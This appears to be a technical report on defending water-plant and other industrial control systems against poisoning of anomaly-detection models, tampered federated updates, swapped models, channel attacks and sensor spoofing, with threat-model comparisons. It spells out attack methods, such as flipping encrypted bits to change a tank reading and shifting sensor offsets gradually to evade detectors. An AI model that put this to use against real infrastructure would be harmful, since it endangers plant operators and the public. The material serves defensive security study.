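The attack budgets are 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training pool. If the pool has $N$ records and the attacker adds $k$, false records make up $k/(N+k)$ of the final set. With $k = 0.1N$, this is $0.1/1.1$, or 9.09%. For the detectors that score one time step at a time, the 10% budget means adding about 27,700 attack records to 276,700 normal ones. Feature noise changes existing records without adding any, so a 10% budget affects 10% of the final set.

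The table gives each detector's F1 score after clean training and its largest loss under any of the 12 combinations.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 time steps | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Density of nearby training records | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector (ABOD) | Angles to nearby records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
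| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error at one time step | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Distance from the main linear patterns | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms (HBOS) | Rarity of each sensor's value | 0.771 | 0.007 |
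| Clusters (CBLOF) | Distance from large clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Distance from a robust average | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The five detectors that performed best on clean data lost the most. Random injection of 1% cut LOF's score to about 0.40, KNN's to 0.34, ABOD's to 0.31 and the LSTM autoencoder's to 0.44. The plain autoencoder's score fell more gradually, to 0.57 at 10% injection.

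A little contamination can matter in KNN because it scores a reading by the distance to its fifth-nearest training record. Five attack records in the right place can make a later attack look normal, however many true records lie elsewhere. PCA fits a few broad patterns to the whole training set, so contaminating 1% of the records barely changes them.

The random data split probably exaggerates the damage to these neighbour-based detectors. Ozbek and colleagues divided the records at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so readings taken seconds apart in one attack could appear in both the injected data and the test set. The results therefore apply more to an attacker who plans to repeat a known attack than to one who tries something new.

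Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at low budgets but severely damaged LOF, KNN and ABOD at a 10% budget. Feature noise had little effect on any detector, but its standard deviation was only 15% of each sensor's own. A steady bias in one direction might do more harm.

The injected SWaT records were ordinary attack records that nobody had optimised against a particular detector, so PCA's small loss doesn't show that it would resist poison designed for it. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which an attacker distorted PCA-based detectors by shifting their model of normal data.

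Screening new records with the previous detector would remove many crude insertions. LOF trained on clean data missed only 14% of the attack records in the test set, but those records would pass the screening, and a patient attacker could begin with them.

### Learning from records that may be false

Another defence is to choose a learning method that limits the effect of false records. In *Resilient Linear Classification*, Park, Weimer and Lee (2017) studied classifiers that separate two labelled classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. They asked how many training records an attacker must alter to make the classifier get an entire class wrong.

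An attacker can corrupt an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) by changing a single training record. SVM training penalises a misclassified record more heavily the further it lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The attacker can move one record so far away that avoiding its penalty outweighs classifying all the others correctly.

A classifier that simply counts mistakes doesn't have this weakness, since a distant record counts only once. It can still get a small class wrong to avoid mistakes in a larger one. Park and colleagues therefore required the classifier to get more than half of the training records in each class right. They proved that this classifier can't get a whole class wrong if the attacker alters fewer than half of the records in each class. No linear classifier of the kinds they considered can tolerate more altered records.

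The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. If each class has $n$ records and the attacker alters $a$ in each, with $a < n/2$, the largest possible error rate in either class is

$$\frac{\min\left(3a,\; a + \frac{n-1}{2}\right)}{n}.$$

With 50 records per class and ten altered in each, it is 60%. This result also assumes that a line could separate the original classes perfectly.

Park and colleagues tested the method on heart recordings, with 37 records in one class and 49 in the other. After the attacker altered a single record, the SVM misclassified an entire class, while the other two methods had a worst error rate of 2.7%. When the attacker altered about 43% of each class, the mistake-counting classifier also failed completely, and the version with the majority rule had a worst error rate of 59%. Because the calculation was slow, they used only a fifth of the training data.

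This method needs labelled examples of both classes, which most plants lack. The SVM in the SWaT comparison learned from a single class, and its scoring formula limits the influence of distant records. Its small loss there therefore doesn't contradict the failure of the SVM here. A plant can also block the most extreme single-record attack by rejecting values that a sensor can't physically produce, if the attacker can't alter the records after this check.

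#### Checking the records against physics

Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026), in *BALLAST*, used a separate physics check to protect a forecasting model. The model predicts water levels and acidity in a simulation based on SWaT. A security program consults the model before changing network addresses, to avoid disrupting the plant at a dangerous moment. The attacker can poison up to 10% of the historian records used for retraining, and succeeds if the model approves a change that takes the plant outside its safe range.

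The check compares the change in a tank's volume with the flows expected from the commands to its valve and pump. If the model's predictions match the sensor readings but the volumes don't balance, the sensor data are probably false and the model has learned to match them. If the predictions suddenly stop matching the readings but the volumes balance, the model is probably wrong. These two rules cut the attack's success rate from 78.5% to 12.1%.

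The check allows an imbalance of up to 0.35 cubic metres an hour. For a tank with a cross-section of 1.5 square metres, as in the earlier example, a false level could drift by almost 4 mm a minute, or 117 mm in half an hour, without exceeding that limit. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also exclude an attacker who changes the readings and the command logs together so that the volumes still balance.

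### What if the same channel corrupts the alarm threshold?

Ozbek and colleagues kept their evaluation data clean and used it to choose a new threshold after each training run. This isolates the effect of poisoning on the model, but they acknowledge that it may make their results too optimistic, since the same fault can reach both the training and evaluation data.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold so that a share $q$ of supposedly normal windows exceeds it, and a share $c$ of those windows, larger than $q$, comes from attacks. Even if the model is perfect and gives every attack window a higher score than every normal one, the detector will catch only

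$$\frac{q}{c}$$

of such windows. With $q = 0.5\%$, it catches half of them when contamination is 1%, and a tenth when it is 5%. At 9.09%, it catches 5.5%.

This failure can occur even if the model learns nothing false, so an isolation forest, whose performance didn't drop in the SWaT comparison, would have no protection against it. Ozbek and colleagues chose their thresholds from labelled data to get the best F1 score, so the formula doesn't apply directly to their work. But attack records labelled "normal" would also count as false alarms in the F1 calculation, which would favour a higher threshold.

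Raising the threshold can also hide an attack when poisoning the model can't. In Kravchik and Shabtai's 2020 experiment, no poison could hide attack 31 at a threshold of 0.1, but a reduced version of the attack passed at 0.2 without any poison.

Besides taking evaluation data from a trusted source, engineers can compare each new threshold with the last one. A large increase without a known change in the plant is a reason to inspect the records before installing the model. The tolerances of a physics check need the same care, because engineers usually set them from past data too.

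### Sites that share model updates

In federated learning, several sites train a model together without pooling their data. Each site trains on its own records and sends a server its update, the resulting change in the model's parameters. In the basic method, federated averaging, the server adds the average update to the shared model:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i.$$

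Here $\theta_t$ is the shared model in round $t$ and $\Delta_i$ is the update from site $i$. This keeps the plants' records private, but it also prevents the server from inspecting them.

An attacker can poison a site's records or change its update directly. If the link to the server is unprotected, the attacker can change the update without controlling the site. With ten sites and simple averaging, multiplying one update by ten gives it as much weight as identical updates from all ten sites.

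Nijsse and colleagues tested both routes with a shared autoencoder. They divided SWaT's normal data into ten periods and treated each as a separate site, with three under the attacker's control. The attacker added recorded or invented readings to the training data at those three sites so that the shared detector would accept particular attacks.

Under federated averaging, replaying recorded attacks in the training data lowered recall on the chosen attacks by 11.7 percentage points over 20 runs. In a smaller comparison of four kinds of false data, recall on the chosen attacks fell by 6.0 to 8.6 points, but the F1 score for the whole test period didn't fall, so an operator who tracked only that score would not have noticed the drop in recall.

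They compared seven ways of combining the updates. The table shows how each coped with false training data.

| Method | How the server treats updates | Poisoned updates accepted | Recall lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Averages them all | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks unusually large updates | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
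| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values, then averages | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to sites whose updates stay alike | 82% and 100% in two attacks | 4.0 and 6.0 in those attacks |
| FLTrust | Compares updates with one from trusted data | 8% to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | 0% | 9.2 |

Krum accepted no poisoned updates but still lost recall, because it used one site's update and discarded the rest. FLTrust did best, but it requires the server to have clean data of its own. When the attacker tampered with the updates directly, FLTrust limited the loss to 1.5 points or less. Federated averaging lost 7.1 points when malicious sites reversed their updates and 8.8 when they enlarged them.

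#### A physics check before training

Nijsse and colleagues then required each site's data to pass a physics check before the server used its update. An algorithm extracted the check's rules from clean records. Some rules link a pump's status to the flow beside it, and others link a tank's level to the flows in and out. A site fails if more than 1% of its rows break a rule. On SWaT, the check rejected all the invented data and none of the ten honest sites. The worst honest site broke the rules in 0.51% of its rows.

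A physics check on the data can't detect direct tampering with an update, since a site can train on genuine data and then alter the update. A server therefore needs both the check and a careful method of combining the updates.

A more capable attacker knows the rules and adjusts the false data to satisfy them. This attacker leaves the pump and valve states alone and changes the other readings just enough to bring them within tolerance. Across five of the methods, these changes removed 55% of the poison's damage on average. The check then rejected the batches that the attacker couldn't repair, which raised the share removed to 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). In one adjusted batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple range limit would have caught.

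How well this check works depends on what the plant measures. Five rules covered 12 of the 35 attack periods in SWaT, and nine covered 20. Nijsse and colleagues added the larger set after the smaller one missed a ten-hour attack, so the larger set may do less well on new attacks. In WADI, where water leaves through unmetered outlets, the rules covered only three of 14 attacks. A boiler and turbine testbed yielded almost no useful rules, and the check accepted every batch there.

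The ten sites were also periods of data from one plant. Real plants differ more, so their legitimate updates would vary more and a malicious one would be harder to detect.

Sending the records to the server for checking would defeat the purpose of federated learning. Nijsse and colleagues therefore built a cryptographic proof that lets a site show that 32 rows sampled at random from 1,024 satisfy the rules, without revealing the rows. Each proof takes 12 seconds to produce. But the proof doesn't show that the site trained on those rows, so a malicious site could prove that one batch satisfies the rules and train on another.

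### Replacing a model on its way to the plant

An attacker on the model-delivery link can skip the slow process of poisoning training data. They can replace the finished model with one that behaves normally except during a planned attack, or leave the neural network unchanged and raise the alarm threshold stored with it. They don't have to keep poisoned data from raising alarms, because neither change goes through the plant's own training.

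The idea also applies outside plants. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) describes a scenario from work by Gu and colleagues in which an attacker alters a pre-trained model while someone downloads it over an unencrypted web connection.

In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues assume that an attacker can't change the forecasting model's weights unnoticed, because a security chip checks them when the machine starts and detects any change from the approved version. They tested attacks that poison the training data but not attacks that replace the model, so this protection remains an assumption. A check at startup could also miss a change made while the machine is running.

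Engineers can test a delivered model by running it on a fixed set of recordings and comparing its scores with those from the training site. This would expose a damaged file or a crude replacement. It could miss a model that misbehaves only on a pattern absent from the recordings, and it won't reveal a changed threshold unless the engineers also compare the alarms. If the poisoning happened before the training site approved the model, the model would pass both the chip's check and the comparison, because it would be the same model the site approved.

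## What does securing the channel prevent, and what does it leave open?

A security chip can reject a tampered model because it has a record of the approved version. Cryptography lets devices make similar checks on readings, commands and training records. Each protection stops certain attacks, but none establishes that a tank is as full as its sensor reports.

### Encryption on its own

Encryption turns a message into a form that only someone with the right key can read. If LIT-101 encrypts its readings, an attacker on the link can't collect them to train a surrogate or use them to time an attack.

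But encryption alone may not stop the attacker from changing a reading. In a stream cipher, a common type of encryption, the sender combines the message $m$ with a secret string of bits $s$:

$$c = m \oplus s.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that each 1 in $s$ flips the corresponding bit of $m$. The receiver flips the same bits back. Suppose an attacker guesses from the operators' target level that the hidden reading is 950 mm. In binary, 950 is 1110110110 and 700 is 1010111100, which differ in three places. The attacker can flip those three bits of $c$ without knowing $s$, and the receiver then decrypts the message as 700.

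### Authentication and freshness

A message authentication code lets the receiver detect messages that were altered or forged on the channel. The sensor and the receiver share a secret key $K$, and the sensor attaches a short code to each message, $t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(m)$. The receiver recalculates the code from the message it received and rejects the message if the two codes differ. A digital signature does the same with a pair of keys. The sensor signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

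An attacker without the key can only guess the code, and a guess at an $n$-bit code succeeds with probability $2^{-n}$. That probability is negligible for a 128-bit code, but not for the shortened codes that some vehicle networks use. At 100 guesses a second, an attacker would need about 47 hours on average to hit a valid 24-bit code, although a receiver that counts failed checks would detect the attack long before then.

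The code must also cover the sensor's name. If LIT-101 and LIT-301 share a key and the code covers only the number, an attacker can pass off a genuine reading from one tank as a reading from the other.

Authentication alone doesn't stop a replay, because yesterday's reading still has a valid code. To prevent this, the sender usually includes a counter in each message, and the receiver rejects any message whose number isn't higher than the last. Both devices have to remember the count through a power cut, or an attacker could replay old messages after a restart.

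A counter doesn't reveal a steady delay, because it still rises as it should if an attacker holds every message for 30 seconds and forwards them in order. A timestamp inside the authenticated message limits the delay, provided that the receiver rejects messages above a certain age. With a limit of two seconds and a level rising by 10 mm a minute, the delay can cause an error of at most about 0.3 mm in the reading. However, timestamps need accurate clocks, and Shahriar and colleagues' attack on cars exploited clock synchronisation.

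The table shows how each protection affects the six powers of a channel attacker. Its entries apply when the attacker has no keys and the cryptography works.

| Attacker's action | Encryption alone | Authentication alone | Authentication and freshness | Signed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Stops it, apart from sizes and timing | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Block | No effect | No effect | A counter reveals the gap once messages resume | Reveals records removed after signing |
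| Delay | No effect | No effect | Timestamps limit it | Reveals an old set if the signature covers a date |
| Replay | No effect | No effect | Stops it | Stops an old set from passing as new if the signature covers a version number |
| Alter | Unreliable | Stops it | Stops it | Reveals changes made after signing |
| Insert | Unreliable | Stops it | Stops it | Reveals records added after signing |

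TLS also stops replays within a connection, but it doesn't limit how old a message can be when it arrives, so a plant where delays matter needs timestamps as well.

### Signing the training data

Training records need protection for longer than live readings, since a model may use them years later. The main official advice is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies issued in May 2025. It recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. It also recommends digitally signing the original data, having whoever revises the data sign the revision, and keeping a signed, append-only log of where the data came from and what happened to them. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, *AI Data Security* advises engineers to abort the run and audit the database.

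Signing each record separately would leave a loophole, because an attacker could delete a pump restart from the historian and every remaining signature would still be valid. A hash chain closes it. Each record $r_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before,

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Deleting, adding or reordering a record changes every later fingerprint. With one reading of the whole plant a second, the historian needs only one signature on the last of the day's 86,400 fingerprints to protect them all.

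The signature protects the data only after it is signed. If the historian signs at midnight, an attacker on the supervisory link can falsify the day's readings before then, and the signature will certify the false version. Signing at the sensor or the PLC shortens this gap. However, in the poisoning attacks by Kravchik and colleagues, the records would still have been validly signed, because the attacker controlled the sensor or the link before the PLC. Similarly, the NSA notes that content credentials, which are signed information on a file's origin and edits, can't by themselves establish that the content is true.

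The same guidance has a rule of thumb that fits plants badly. It treats slow changes in a model's inputs or performance as more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. That may hold for most incidents, but the poisoning experiments on water-plant data worked by moving the readings in small steps. An operator who dismisses gradual change as pump wear would miss such an attack.

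Signing the finished model also helps, as long as the signature covers the alarm threshold and a version number as well as the weights. Without the version number, an attacker on the model-delivery link could reinstall an old model whose weaknesses they already know, and its signature would still be valid.

### Blocking and traffic analysis

Authentication codes and signatures can't guarantee that a message arrives. An attacker who cuts a cable, jams a radio link or floods a network can still stop data from reaching a detector, however well that data is protected. Authentication helps a little if every message has a counter, because a missing number shows that something went wrong. The software can then report "no data" instead of repeating the last value, although it can't distinguish an attack from a fault such as a loose connector.

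Encrypted traffic also reveals when messages pass, how long they are and which devices exchange them. Suppose the PLC reports the state of pump P-101 only when it changes. An attacker who sees one short message after hours of silence can infer that the pump has just switched, then block the next few level readings when they matter most. Reporting at fixed intervals with messages of equal length removes this clue but sends a lot of redundant data. Plants that already poll every device once a second get most of this benefit without adding traffic.

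Timing can help the defender too. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends that plants without secure communication watch for devices that appear to send messages too often. If LIT-101 normally sends one reading a second and the receiver gets two, someone may be inserting forgeries. The defender can check this without knowing what the messages contain.

### When the false data carry valid credentials

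An attacker who compromises an endpoint such as LIT-101 can make it send a false level reading, signed with its own key and carrying a fresh counter and the correct time. The receiver's checks all pass, because they test which device sent the message and whether anyone changed it on the way.

Intruders can get such control without breaking any cryptography. The April 2026 guidance, from CISA and four other US departments and agencies, describes attackers who stole login credentials from an office network and could move into the plant's network if the two shared accounts. Others compromised a vendor's software updates or used remote access that a plant had left open for its suppliers. Once inside, they can use the plant's own engineering tools, a practice known as living off the land.

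In a "zero trust" approach to security, defenders assume that a breach has already happened. Every user and device must show that it is entitled to each action, wherever it sits on the network. For plants, CISA recommends sending all remote access through one hardened machine, a jump host, and asking for a second proof of identity before anyone changes firmware or control logic. Read and write permissions can be set for single data points in a PLC, so that an account that only needs to read the tank's level can't also switch the pump.

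Authentication still makes it harder to falsify many sensors at once. On an unprotected network, one intruder in the right place might rewrite every reading. If each device has its own key, the intruder has to take over devices one by one and may control only some of the sensors. That matters for a detector that compares sensors, because replaying old readings on only some of them can be easier to detect than an attack with no concealment.

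How much signing protects a plant depends on which devices hold the keys. In many plants, the sensors send plain electrical signals to a PLC, and only the PLC can sign the readings. An attacker who takes over that PLC can falsify all of its sensors' readings and give them valid signatures. In Erba and colleagues' tests, controlling one PLC's readings was enough to hide part of an attack.

### When the sensor measures a false signal

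An attacker can also falsify the physical signal before the sensor converts it to a number, without tampering with any device. This is called sensor spoofing, and a crude example is warming a temperature probe with a lighter. The probe, its key and its software all work properly, but the signed message reports the temperature near the lighter instead of the temperature the probe was installed to measure.

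Satellite navigation is an obvious target because civilian receivers have traditionally accepted unauthenticated signals. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) tested whether combining satellite positions with lidar and motion sensors protects a self-driving car. It often does, but the software relies more on the satellite position when data from the other sensors is less certain, and the attack exploits those moments. In simulations based on six recordings of real drives, the attack with the best settings shifted the estimated position enough to send the car off the road at least 97% of the time, and into oncoming traffic at least 91.3% of the time. These tests transmitted no radio signals, so they did not measure the attack's range.

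In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, Sato and colleagues (2025) aimed laser pulses at the roof-mounted lidar sensor of a car travelling at 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away. The false pulses made real objects disappear from the scan. The attack had a success rate of 96% and kept working until the car was 20 metres from the obstacle, about its braking distance. The attack required a purpose-built system to find and track the sensor.

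Sound can affect sensors that aren't designed to detect it. An accelerometer chip contains a tiny mass on springs, and a tone at the right pitch makes the mass vibrate. *WALNUT* (Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers with a loudspeaker at close range and could bias the output of more than half of them. An attacker might use this method to send false readings to a system that predicts bearing wear from vibration, though an attacker who can put a loudspeaker next to the machine may have simpler options.

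These attacks need equipment, proximity and a suitable sensor, and they usually reach only one or a few sensors. Adding a second instrument that works on a different principle is therefore a strong defence. For example, a signal that falsifies the reading of an ultrasonic sensor at the top of a tank doesn't affect a pressure gauge at the bottom. CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in plants suggests training staff to check a model's output against other sources, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings and their own senses.

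### How a physical watermark exposes a false reading

A controller can add a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to its commands and check whether the sensor readings show the water responding to it. This check can expose some false readings even when they carry valid signatures.

The single-number plant that Khojasteh and colleagues analysed shows how this works. Its state changes according to $X_{k+1} = aX_k + U_k + W_k$, where $W_k$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose the controller receives a reading $Y_k$ and sends the command

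$$U_k = -gY_k + E_k.$$

The first term pushes the state back towards its target, and $E_k$ is the watermark, a random number with mean zero and variance $s^2$. As before, the detector subtracts the predicted value, here $aY_k + U_k$, from the next reading. This normally leaves only the noise $W_k$.

Now an attacker replays old readings. The recording contains the plant's response to an old watermark $E'_k$, but the detector expects a response to the new one. What remains is

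$$W'_k + E'_k - E_k,$$

where $W'_k$ is the old noise. Without a watermark, the last two terms vanish and the replay looks perfectly normal. With one, the variance of the remainder rises from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2 + 2s^2$.

The watermark keeps the plant from settling as well as it could. In this example, it multiplies the variance of the plant's state by $1 + s^2/\sigma^2$. With $s^2 = 0.1\sigma^2$, the variance is 10% higher even when no one is attacking. The detector then needs about 450 readings before a replay's extra variance amounts to three standard errors of normal variation. It needs fewer if it multiplies each remainder by the watermark that was sent and averages the products. This average is zero in normal operation and $-s^2$ during a replay, and the difference reaches three standard errors after about 90 readings. Raising $s^2$ to $0.5\sigma^2$ reduces that to 18 readings,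 but makes the plant's variance 50% higher than it would be without a watermark.

Ninety seconds is quick for a tank with one reading a second, but too slow to be useful for a car. The extra movement also wears out valves, which is one of the effects Pasikhani and colleagues intended their delayed-message attack to cause. A pump that can only switch on and off can't carry a small random signal, so the engineer would have to vary when it switches or use a valve instead.

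Some false readings keep the watermark's effect. If an attacker adds a constant 100 mm to the true level, the reported level still rises and falls with the random commands. In a tank, where $a$ is close to 1, the added 100 mm almost cancels when the detector compares one reading with the next. Only the jump at the first false reading stands out, and an attacker can avoid it by adding the 100 mm gradually. Watermarking works best against replays and invented readings from an attacker who can't see the commands.

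### What does it cost to protect an old plant?

According to CISA, plants often turn off the secure version of a protocol because it complicates integration or shuts out older equipment. Contrary to usual practice in offices, the agency advises most plants to prioritize authentication over secrecy, particularly where encryption could slow or complicate a safety-critical system.

Securing the channel adds latency. The extra computing is trivial for a modern server, but an old controller may not have time for it. If a pair of security gateways added four milliseconds (a hypothetical figure), a PLC that reads its sensors every 100 milliseconds would barely be affected, but a motion controller that acts every millisecond couldn't use them. Machine learning also adds delay, and according to the December 2025 guidance, this matters most where a model takes part in control.

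Someone has to install a key in every device, replace it when it expires and revoke it when a contractor leaves. CISA argues that signatures are safer than full encryption because an expired certificate won't stop the plant if the readings remain legible. This is true only if the receiver keeps using readings whose signatures fail the check, but then the controller will also act on readings forged by an attacker. A failed check therefore has to raise an alarm that somebody investigates. Plants also need emergency accounts for when the normal login fails, and someone has to monitor those accounts.

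A twenty-year-old PLC may never support signatures. The next best solution is a gateway beside it that wraps the old protocol in a TLS connection. This stops an attacker on the long stretch between gateways from altering the readings. An attacker who reaches the short stretch between the PLC and its gateway can still alter them, and the gateway will send the false readings over TLS just as it would send true ones.

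CISA also suggests encrypting selectively. It recommends more protection for the parts of a message that show what the message does, such as memory addresses and function codes, than for frequent updates of process values, which CISA describes as often less sensitive. This advice is reasonable for a plant without machine learning, but in a plant with an anomaly detector, an eavesdropper needs those values to train a surrogate model.

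The agency's December 2025 guidance distinguishes engineering configuration data, such as network and logic diagrams, from ephemeral data, such as pressures and flow rates. Configuration data have lasting value to an attacker. Ephemeral data can also become lasting once a model trains on them, because the model may retain them in statistical form. A plant that sends its readings to a vendor for training therefore has a reason to encrypt that link, even if it leaves the sensor link unencrypted.

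### Pushing data out and falling back

A model that uses the plant's data may not need a connection into the plant. CISA recommends architectures in which the plant pushes data out, directly or through a broker, and the AI system has no standing access to the control network. One-way transfers and audited staging areas strengthen the separation. A data diode enforces one-way transfer in hardware.

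A data diode that only lets data out protects the plant from an intruder who takes over the model's server. The intruder can see the readings but can't reach pump P-101. The diode doesn't protect the model from false readings, because it passes a false level outward just as easily as a true one. If the detector runs inside the plant but is retrained outside, each new model also has to come in by some route, and an attacker on that route can bypass the diode.

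The guidance also recommends that operators define when a system should stop using the model and return to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the model's outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. It advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, and states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

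A fallback to conventional control logic helps when the model fails. If a poisoned forecast would run the pump dry, logic that cuts off the pump when the tank level is low can prevent it. But conventional logic reads the same sensors as the model, and a false level reading misled an ordinary PLC in the SWaT experiments. An attacker who knows that the older controller is easier to deceive might block the model's inputs to trigger the fallback. The cut-off therefore works best when it depends on a separate switch in the tank that is wired to the pump and not connected to the network.

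### Does the cryptography itself hold?

A signature or key prevents attacks only if the attacker cannot break the underlying mathematics. In the Dolev-Yao model, this assumption is explicit and is called perfect cryptography. The assumption became harder to rely on in early December 2026.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so they have always existed and a software patch to one product won't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer algorithms that NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years,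 and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

The US government had hinted at the findings three days earlier. In *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the two agencies assessed that the affected cryptography faced no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the accompanying guidance calls for them to remove several widely used algorithms but doesn't describe those algorithms as broken. It allows larger versions of older ones, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap.

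The public therefore does not know which algorithms are weak. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he received a briefing and advises people to assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Those two families provide most of the public-key cryptography now in use. His assumption is sensible for planning, but neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed it.

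If Prince is right, the damage in a plant would depend on what each key does. TLS normally uses public-key methods to agree on a session key and to check certificates. An attacker who could break the key agreement could read the traffic, including any they had recorded earlier, while one who could forge signatures could imitate SCADA to the PLC, or sign a poisoned dataset or a replacement model. An authentication code doesn't use public-key mathematics if an engineer installs its key by hand in both devices. A small plant could use this method for its sensor link, but installing keys by hand becomes laborious with hundreds of devices.

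The NSA warns, in the passage that Tsai reproduces, that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. A year of tank readings from 2026 would still show in 2030 how the tank fills and how the pump responds, and an attacker could train a good surrogate on them unless the plant had changed.

The replacements also rest on mathematical assumptions, and researchers are using AI to test them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July 2026, describes an attack that its model found on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. In late November, the company published further work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the post-quantum standards, and concluded that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST (2026) assessed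 Anthropic's recent results and remains confident in its standards. It urges organisations to speed up the transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

Plants will find this harder than web companies do. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. Sending one over a 9,600-bit-per-second line to a remote pump house would take about two seconds. Engineers can avoid signing every reading by using post-quantum methods only to set up a connection and short authentication codes after that. Equipment whose algorithms are fixed in hardware is a harder problem. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to complete the change, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, Matishak and Martin report. A controller that a utility buys today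 and keeps for twenty years will still be running in 2046. If it can't accept a new algorithm, the utility will have to replace it early or put another gateway in front of it.

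## How should the threat model of a particular system be written?

Researchers who attack the same kind of detector disagree about where an intruder would be. Kravchik and colleagues place the intruder at the sensor. Sensors often stand far apart across a large site while the PLC sits in a guarded building, so they reason that an intruder can replace, reprogram or imitate a sensor without getting onto the network between the PLC and SCADA. Erba and colleagues place the intruder on that network, because a utility's pumping stations can be kilometres from its reservoirs and an intruder might attach a device to the line or take over one station. In ConAML, Li and colleagues assume the attacker can reach some exposed sensors but cannot read the rest, because they expect the control centre to be well defended.

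| | Kravchik and colleagues | Erba and colleagues | Li and colleagues (ConAML) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The sensor, or its link to the PLC | Between the PLC and SCADA | Some sensors, or their connection to the control centre |
| Reading | Past values from the sensors | Everything, or one station's readings | Only the hijacked sensors |
| Writing | One sensor or a few | Everything, or a limited set of readings | Only the hijacked sensors, within linear physical rules |
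| Knowledge of the model | Full, including the retraining schedule | Full in one attack; in the others, at most that it uses deep learning | None, but the attacker has similar data and knows the physical rules |
| Time limit | The gaps between retrainings | Before the next reading is due | One sampling period |
| Who receives the false data | The PLC and the detector | SCADA and the detector | The control centre, which also makes the decisions |

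Kravchik and colleagues call their setup "much more realistic" than one in which the attacker controls the plant's internal network as well as the sensor. This comparison doesn't show whether a sensor is easier to reach than the supervisory link alone. If a plant keeps its sensors in one locked hall and sends its SCADA traffic over a radio link, the supervisory link is probably easier to reach.

Li and colleagues object that the attacker in Erba and colleagues' work can see every reading. That is true of most of the experiments, but one of the attackers reads only the sensors that they can also change.

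### What the position changes

Suppose the PLC opens the inlet valve when LIT-101 reads 500 mm and closes it at 800 mm, and the tank is safe between 200 and 1,000 mm. An attacker on the sensor link subtracts 300 mm from every reading. The PLC now opens the valve at a true level of 800 mm and closes it at 1,100 mm, so the false readings alone push the tank out of its safe range. The reported level still moves between 500 and 800 mm and rises and falls with the flows. The attacker's main difficulty is introducing the 300 mm offset without a visible jump.

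On the supervisory link, the same subtraction doesn't affect the water level. The PLC receives the true level and closes the valve at 800 mm, while the control room screen shows 500 mm. To make the tank overflow, the attacker also needs a way to send commands to the PLC, or an operator who believes the screen and opens the valve by hand. Erba and colleagues leave this step out of their study. But an attacker on this link can send whatever readings the detector reproduces most accurately, because those readings don't control the plant.

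The attacker's position also determines which defences work. Comparing the PLC's copy of the level with SCADA's copy exposes an attacker on the supervisory link, but not one on the sensor link, because both copies then contain the same false value. A second level sensor helps only if the attacker can't reach it too. Kravchik and colleagues point out that redundant sensors usually have the same location, protection and supplier, so they guard against faults better than against deliberate attacks.

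Erba and colleagues note that an intruder on the historian or on the computer that runs the detector could hide an attack in the same way. The threat model for a plant that encrypts its supervisory link therefore still has to cover those two machines.

### How much should the attacker know?

Kravchik and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector, because state-backed groups often attack industrial plants. Details can also leak in more ordinary ways, such as through a vendor that sells similar detectors to many plants, a contractor who keeps a copy, or a backup left on an office server. A utility can change a stolen password in minutes, but retraining a stolen model on similar data will probably produce a similar model.

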